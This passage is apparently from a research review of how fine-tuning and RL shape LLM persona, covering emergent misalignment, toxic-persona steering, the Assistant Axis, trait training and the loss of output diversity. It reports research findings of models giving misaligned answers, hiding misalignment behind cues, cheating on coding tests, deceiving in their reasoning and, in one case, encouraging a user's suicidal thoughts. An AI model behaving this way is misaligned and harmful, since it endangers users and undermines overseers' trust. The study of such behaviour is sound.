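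The source of the training answers also affects misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues used an inoculation prompt while training GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When the test included this prompt, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself.

### Persona features inside the network

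Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in GPT-4o's activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's pretraining data, then recorded which features became more active after tuning on bad advice. They used steering to test each of the 1,000 features whose activity increased most. Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes.

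The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The average increase in its activation also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Several of the other strong features respond to sarcasm, including long satirical passages of bad advice.

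The steering is causal evidence, and it explains why insecure code is connected to bank robbery. If a feature for villains makes flawed code more probable, training can lower its loss by strengthening that feature, which also makes other villainous behavior more likely. RL provided a second kind of evidence, because some of the reasoning models that the researchers had rewarded for wrong answers referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

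This autoencoder was trained on a base model, so it would miss any feature that tuning created. The toxic persona feature became more active even when only 5% of the tuning data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. The increase could be an early sign of the hidden misalignment that cues bring out, but nobody seems to have measured the feature in those models with and without the cue.

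Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found similar directions without an autoencoder. According to *The Assistant Axis*, they derived "persona vectors" from descriptions of traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. With these vectors, they could detect a shift in character caused by fine-tuning, and they proposed steering against it during training.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) uses the same autoencoder to examine the features whose activation fell most after tuning on bad advice. The largest fall was in a feature that responds to explanatory text on the web and, in chats, to the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Turning this feature back up reduced both misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% in all the misaligned models. Turning such features down in the original model, however, misaligned it only to a limited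 extent. OpenAI infers that the toxic features drive misalignment, while the assistant features protect against it.

Post-training strengthens the features of a helpful adviser, while training on bad advice weakens them and strengthens the features of a villain. A base model also has the villain features, but its adviser features are presumably weaker, which fits Evans's finding that base models end up worse than assistant models.

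### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (January 2026) measures how far a model is from its usual character at any moment. The researchers wrote instructions for 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, which gives 1,200 answers. After discarding the answers that did not fit the role, they averaged the activations in a middle layer over the rest. They did the same for the model's default behaviour. The axis is the difference

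v = average for the default Assistant − average over all the roles.

The further a model's activations lie along v, the more the model resembles the Assistant. In all three models studied, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, v was close to the main direction along which the roles differ. The consultant and reviewer roles lie near the Assistant, and the bard and ghost roles lie at the other end.

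Something like the axis exists before post-training. When the researchers ran the Gemma assistant's answers through its base model, they found nearly identical main directions in the two models. This is weak evidence, because both models were reading the same text. In a better test, they steered the base versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B along the axis while the models completed sentences like "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious calling. So the Assistant seems to draw on helpful human characters from the pretraining text, and post-training adds that it is an AI.

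To test whether models stay in character, the researchers had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns each. Conversations about code or editing kept the models near the Assistant end. Conversations about emotional problems, or about whether the AI was conscious, moved all three models well away from it. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B at first answered a distressed user cautiously, but later claimed a special relationship with them and then encouraged their suicidal thoughts.

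A long conversation may matter less here than the word "drift" suggests. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that answer moved from the previous one. The history still matters indirectly, because people rarely open a conversation with the kind of message that comes at the end of these conversations. Sending those late messages on their own would show how much the history matters.

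The study also tested a remedy called activation capping. If v has length 1 and h stands for the activations at a layer, the method replaces h by

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. At a position of 2 with τ = 5, the method adds 3v and brings the model back to 5. At 6 it changes nothing. With capping, Llama recognised the same user's messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. On prompts designed to draw the model into a harmful role, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. Low positions were only moderately correlated with harm, though (r between 0.39 and 0.52), as one would expect when an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant.

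### Training good behaviour in one domain

Training on good answers might improve a model's character, since a few thousand bad ones can damage it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They listed 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write difficult conversations that call for these traits in 12 domains. Each conversation had its own grading criteria. These conversations replaced 5% of the usual RL training data. A baseline model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

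The researchers then ran 53 alignment, safety and health tests not built from this dataset. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

Because the first experiment's training covered many domains, a second experiment restricted the 5% to health conversations and tested the model on other subjects. The model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, with an average gain of 11.3 points. The table gives four of the results, scored from 0 to 1, where higher means better behaviour.

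| Test | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). The first is large, although 0.400 is still a lot of cheating. In the opposite experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues left out all health and science conversations, and the model still improved on health tests.

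Another control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. It did not significantly improve results on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the traits improved results on seven. The gains therefore came from rewarding the traits, as exposure to the conversations alone was not enough.

More frequent refusals explain some of the change. The trait-trained model refused or partly refused 23.9% of the alignment prompts, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chats, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. But the trait-trained model was still ahead on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only prompts that both models answered.

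The results also call for caution because many of the tests are internal to OpenAI, so outsiders cannot repeat them. The gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 tests that use data from real users. The trait-trained model also beat the baseline by 7.1 points on a software engineering test, which has no obvious connection with fairness or humility. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model being better in general rather than having a better character.

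The tests covered topics that were new to the health-trained model, but they often measured traits it had already been trained on. For example, admitting to an invented medical citation and admitting to a faked coding result are both forms of honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and regard it as part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits underlie many kinds of good behaviour. Their survey of OpenAI models gives the hypothesis modest support. Scores on different alignment tests were correlated more than chance would explain, but the average correlation was only about 0.11.

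Good traits may also persist through later harmful fine-tuning. Tuning on bad medical advice lowered the trait-trained model's score on the alignment questions by 0.07 and a comparison model's by 0.46. But the comparison model had not been through RL, so any large amount of RL might have produced this resistance.

### A character that fades outside chat

Maiya and colleagues trained small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to take on sarcastic, remorseful, poetic and other characters without instructions in the prompt. They also trained a classifier to identify which of 11 characters had written a chat answer.

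A later experiment gave ten of these characters a different kind of work. The model acted as an agent, with a long system prompt, a list of software tools and a task that ended in sending an email. The classifier then read only the body of the email. Its score for each character is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of texts it assigned to that character that were really by it, and R is the share of the character's texts that it found. Macro-F1 is the average over characters, and guessing among 11 would give about 0.09.

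| Text and training | Macro-F1 for the three models |
|---|---|
| Chat answers, full character training | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| Agents' emails, full character training | 0.29 to 0.55 |
| Agents' emails, first training stage only | 0.18 to 0.26 |
| Agents' emails, no character training | about chance |

Character training carried over to the emails, since recognition was well above chance and rose with each stage, but most of the signal was lost. The drop varied widely between characters.

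Some of the loss may be a classifier error, since the classifier was trained on chat answers and emails were unfamiliar to it. Character is also harder to detect in an email, because a sarcastic employee may still write politely on someone else's behalf. To separate these effects, the experimenter removed the tools and agent instructions and asked the models only to draft the email. Most of the gap disappeared, even though the classifier was still scoring emails and the characters had the same reason to be polite. Those two explanations can therefore account for only a minor part of the loss, and running the model as an agent seems to have weakened the character.

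### What persona inference leaves out

Persona inference accounts well for which traits spread together. It explains why training on code with hidden flaws leads a model to praise dictators, why the same flaws do much less harm when the user in the training data asks for them, and why training a model to be honest about medicine might make it cheat less on coding tasks. The steering experiments support it with evidence from inside the network.

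On its own, the persona-inference theory predicts little about how far a trait will spread. Training on chats or code changes which persona the model expects on inputs of that kind. If the model expects the same persona everywhere, the change reaches every situation, and emergent misalignment follows. If it can expect a different persona in each context, the change may stay limited to inputs like the training data. Both outcomes are consistent with the theory, so it can explain why a trained character fades in new situations only if it also includes a rule about which contexts share a persona.

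Evans suggests part of such a rule. To fit the insecure code, the model needs to be malicious only when it writes code, but it becomes malicious in general because every training example is consistent with general malice and none counts against it. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed in good chats, which did count against it, the misalignment appeared only when certain cues were present. But the trained characters faded in agent tasks even though their training included no agent tasks that rewarded a neutral manner. Perhaps the models had already learned firm habits for using tools, and the short chat training did not change them.

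Similarity between inputs probably explains the rest. In their work on emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues compared how tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and for unrelated test questions. The more a question's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before tuning, the more similar the shifts were, at least at the last token of the prompt. Evans likewise found more misalignment when questions were formatted like the coding data.

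Trained traits can carry over to agent work, though. The model that Jagadeesh and colleagues trained on traits in many domains also became less deceptive when using tools, although they had not rewarded good behaviour in tool use. It was an OpenAI model trained with RL, and its other training data may have included many agent tasks. The characters that faded, by contrast, came from short fine-tuning of models with at most 8 billion parameters. Training those small models on the same characters with RL, and large ones with SFT, would show whether the difference comes from size or training method.

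## Variety, calibration and the ability to imitate other speakers

Training a model to speak as one character may make it worse at speaking as anyone else. A base model learns from text by many kinds of writers, so it spreads its probability over many possible continuations. An assistant usually needs to give one good answer, and post-training pushes it to concentrate its probability there.

The two training objectives explain much of the difference. Suppose people answer "yes" to a survey question 70% of the time, and let q be the probability that a model gives to "yes". In pretraining, the average loss on such text is

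−0.7·ln q − 0.3·ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.7, the true share. Now suppose RL gives the model one point whenever its answer matches that of a randomly chosen person. The average reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest at q = 1. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model softens this effect. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible result of training is

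π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the average reward for answer y and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model says "yes" 70% of the time, the trained model says it 78% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 0.1. RL can therefore narrow a model's answers even when it works exactly as intended.

### Better summaries, less variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured both the benefit of RL from human feedback (RLHF) for generalisation and its harm to diversity. They tuned LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, then used about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries to train a reward model for RLHF. They tested the tuned models out of distribution (OOD) on summarising news articles. They also tested existing supervised fine-tuned (SFT) and RLHF versions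 of LLaMA 7B on following instructions, with a set of multi-step instructions as the hardest OOD test. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer was better than a reference answer.

RLHF beat SFT on familiar and unfamiliar inputs in both tasks. Performance fell by about the same amount for both methods between Reddit posts and news articles, but it fell much less for RLHF on the multi-step instructions. The news result relies on GPT-4's judgments. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time, while human judges preferred each model's summaries 30% of the time. That check is too small to overturn the result, but it doesn't support RLHF's lead on news.

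To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. One measure counts distinct word sequences, with a correction for length. Another turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and takes

1 − the average cosine similarity between pairs.

RLHF summaries of the same post were much less varied than SFT summaries on two measures. A third measure, which counts how often summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. Across summaries of different posts, RLHF reduced variety only a little, so the lost variety was mostly among summaries of the same post.

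Increasing the KL penalty lowered both variety and quality. The formula above does not predict this, since a larger penalty should keep the model closer to its more varied SFT starting point. The researchers saw no meaningful loss of variety in their first tests on instruction following, though they suspect their measures work badly on long answers.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Kirk and colleagues compared RLHF with SFT, so their results don't measure any variety that SFT had already removed from the base model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used the base model as their baseline in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, on 15 tasks that included maths, code, summaries, stories and contested questions. The table shows how each stage changed the variety of meaning, as a percentage of the base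 model's.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (writes out its reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (RL only) | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The figures probably understate the loss of variety, because Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 to keep the comparison fair. The developers recommend 1.0 for the base model, which would have made its answers more varied.

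Applying RL directly to the base model removed little variety, so RL does not always reduce variety as much as Kirk and colleagues found. This approach also improved quality less, with RL-Zero models solving 50% to 61% of school maths problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

The SFT data seem to affect variety a great deal. Think was trained on about 2.3 million answers from two teacher models. Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint and was trained on answers from a wider range of sources. Afterwards, it had regained about 40% of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this recovery to the wider range of sources, although the new data also differed in other ways, such as leaving out the written reasoning.

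*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison between Qwen3-1.7B models tuned on the same number of solutions from either twelve teachers or one, then trained with RL. The model with twelve teachers did better on puzzles and maths when the models had many attempts. Choosing solutions that took different routes to the answer helped even when they all came from one teacher. Varied data can therefore improve generalisation as well as preserve variety, much as varied prompts helped in Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiments.

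Training can also reward variety directly. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty to ordinary RLHF. On Reddit summaries, this increased variety by an average of 18% in a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 14% in a three-billion-parameter one, while keeping a good balance with quality. Some of the trade-off that Kirk and colleagues measured therefore comes from the training method.

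### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers?

A model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied, and nobody would want that variety back. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring variety among all answers, D_a, and among correct answers only, D_c. The share of the loss that is a real narrowing is

(fall in D_c) / (fall in D_a).

Suppose post-training lowers D_a from 0.30 to 0.12 and D_c from 0.20 to 0.11 (invented figures). D_a falls by 0.18 and D_c by 0.09, so half of the loss in D_a is real narrowing and the other half comes from removing errors.

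Good answers made up less than 10% of the lost variety on one programming test, 38% on another, 57% to 64% in maths, and 83% on instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required format. Post-training therefore reduces the number of different good answers a model offers, though on some tasks nearly all of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers.

Taking the most common of several answers helps the base model more than Think because the base model's answers vary more. On school maths, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to about 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. Think already scored 93% with a single answer, so its users lose little from the reduced variety.

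Both finished assistants lost 63% of the base model's variety in creative writing, yet a language model picked their stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. An assistant is therefore the better choice for someone who wants one story, but a teacher who wants thirty different ones for a class might prefer the base model, if enough of its stories are readable. Measuring variety by wording alone would not detect the loss of variety, because Think's stories used a much wider range of word sequences than the base model's but were more alike in meaning.

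### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Among all the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% should be correct. Researchers often sort answers into groups by probability and calculate the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − average probability_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total.

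Suppose a base model answers 100 questions. It assigns a probability of 60% to 50 of its answers, of which 30 are right, and 90% to the other 50, of which 45 are right. Its accuracy is 75% and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The assistant assigns 95% to all 100 of its answers and gets 80 right. It is more accurate, but its ECE is 15 points, and a user can no longer use its probabilities to decide which answers to check.

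OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, GPT-4's expected calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, states that pretrained models are often well calibrated and that RLHF may make them less so by shifting probability towards the likelier answers.

Newer assistants show related problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made biased predictions of a coin flip, and *Represented but misread* reports that assistants overreact to stated base rates. Neither experiment measured calibration across ordinary questions, so they don't show whether the GPT-4 result holds for assistants in 2026.

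This kind of poor calibration concerns token probabilities. An assistant that always picks the same answer could still accurately write that it is 70% sure. Most users see only the text, so the accuracy of such statements matters more to them.

### Random numbers and games

A model should do worse on tasks with no single best answer if it concentrates its probability on a few answers. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested models on random number generation, rock-paper-scissors, hide-and-seek and creative writing, and base models consistently did better than their assistant versions. When asked for a random number, the assistants favoured 7. In some game positions, their next move was almost fully predictable.

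Being predictable is a disadvantage in games like rock-paper-scissors. If an assistant plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, an opponent who notices can always play paper, winning 60% of the rounds and losing 20%. Against a player who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability, no strategy can do better than break even on average.

These are clear cases of a negative Δ. Models that did better on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks, so developers would not find the problem with the usual tests. The problem matters less when an assistant can run code, because one line of Python will produce a good random number. No such tool exists for an original plot, and West and Potts found that assistants tended to produce pleasant writing rather than original writing.

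### Writing in someone else's style

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, tested how well models continue other people's writing. They gave each model the first 500 words of a text from a varied collection of British English and compared its continuation with the real one. Base models continued the text, but assistants tended to summarise it or answer questions in it, so the researchers instructed the assistants to continue "in the same manner and style".

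They scored every text on six dimensions of style, such as how narrative it is. For each dimension d, a model's score is

b_d = average of (human continuation − model's continuation) / SE_d,

where SE_d is the standard error of the shift between the two halves of the human texts. The overall score is the length of the list of six scores, and zero would be perfect. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human style, with a shift about as large as the one between the halves of the originals. The much older davinci-002 also did very well on a dimension where most assistants failed.

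This score can miss a loss of range because positive and negative differences cancel. Suppose one human text has a value of −10 on some dimension and another has +10. A model that writes both at 0 gets a perfect average difference of zero, even though it has given both texts the same style. The plots of individual texts are more informative, and show that the assistant version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts and gave them all nearly the same style.

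Llama 3.1 is the only true pair of base and assistant models in the comparison, and all the models are from 2025 or earlier. The base models' advantage disappeared in Czech because the Llama models and davinci-002 could not produce usable Czech text, so a user would have to choose an assistant. Even the best of these, Claude 3 Opus, matched human style much less well than most models did in English.

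### Knowledge of populations

Imitating a population requires knowing how common each answer is. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested this knowledge with ten official and survey datasets about the United States. A typical question was whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. They compared the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" with the true shares, or asked the model to choose a range for the probability.

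If D is the total difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones, averaged over the groups in question, the score is

S = 100 · max(1 − D / D_0, 0).

On yes-or-no questions, D_0 is the difference for the better of two ignorant guesses, which are 50% for everyone and the more common answer for everyone. If the true share of "yes" answers is 20%, always guessing "no" gives D_0 = 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. A model that predicts 30% then has D = 0.2 and scores 50, while one that predicts 40% scores zero.

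Plečko and colleagues compared five base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their assistant versions on 94 tasks that described people by two to five traits. Overall, each assistant did as well as its base model or better. Many of the gains were from a score of zero, and post-training lowered the score on a few tasks. The overall results are evidence against a general loss of knowledge about populations.

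It is weak evidence, though, because none of the models did well. The best average score of any open model on the 94 tasks was 33. On a subset of 63 tasks, giving the overall share as the answer for every group would have scored 46, more than any model tested, including GPT-4.1. Scores also cannot fall below zero, so a model's answers can become much more or less accurate while its score stays at zero.

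The open models could also state a population's habits better than they could answer like a random member of it. They scored up to 41 on the simpler tasks and 33 on the harder ones when they chose a range for the probability, but only 22 and 17 when the researchers measured the probabilities the models gave to each answer. The title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* expresses the same contrast.

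### Lost ability or changed default?

Researchers disagree about how to classify these changes. According to *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on gwern.net, preference training causes a severe loss of creativity, well beyond the intended change into an assistant. On this view, variety is part of generalisation. For example, if 60% of a population supports a policy and 40% opposes it, an assistant that always gives the majority's answer will produce a poll with 100% support, even though each simulated respondent is believable.

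The alternative view is that post-training changed only the model's default behavior. An assistant gives its best answer because users normally want that, but it could still give other answers if asked. If so, the right prompt or sampling method should restore the variety.

Whether sampling can recover the variety lost in training depends on how training changed the probabilities. Suppose a base model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and tuning sharpens them to 87%, 11% and 2%. Sampling at a temperature of 4 restores the original figures almost exactly. If tuning instead produces 10%, 85% and 5%, no temperature can restore them, because temperature never changes which answer is most likely. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Verine and colleagues (2025) found that temperature cannot recover the lost variety. Changing the temperature also had no systematic effect in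 the style benchmark.

As another change at the time of use, Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning, in case the reasoning was making the answers alike. Accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on six tasks with checkable answers, but variety hardly changed. They conclude that changes at the time of use cannot solve the problem on their own. That is too strong for what they tested, because removing the reasoning is quite different from asking for variety. They could, for example, have asked for sixteen different answers in one reply or assigned a different character to each attempt.

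Prompts have large effects on style. Milička and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote very differently with ChatGPT's long system prompt than with a short request to continue the text. With the long prompt, it wrote more like newer OpenAI models than like itself with the short prompt. Some of what looks like a trained-in voice may therefore come from the system prompt. But the assistant version of Llama 3.1 failed to match the style of some texts although it had been told to, so a simple request is not always enough.

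The loss of variety was greatest on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, where a single perspective would do the most harm. Think's SFT stage removed 78% of the base model's variety there. The model's answers after this stage still contradicted one another quite often, which could mean that it kept several points of view or that it was merely inconsistent. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell which, because they measured how far apart the answers were without identifying the opinions in them.

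In surveys with fixed options, researchers may be able to get round the problem by asking the assistant to describe groups instead of imitating their members. They can ask what share of each group would choose each option, then use a random-number generator to draw respondents in those proportions. The results will be only as good as the model's estimates, which the population benchmark suggests are poor. The method also doesn't extend to open questions, where researchers need a thousand different people's own words and have no list of options to draw from.
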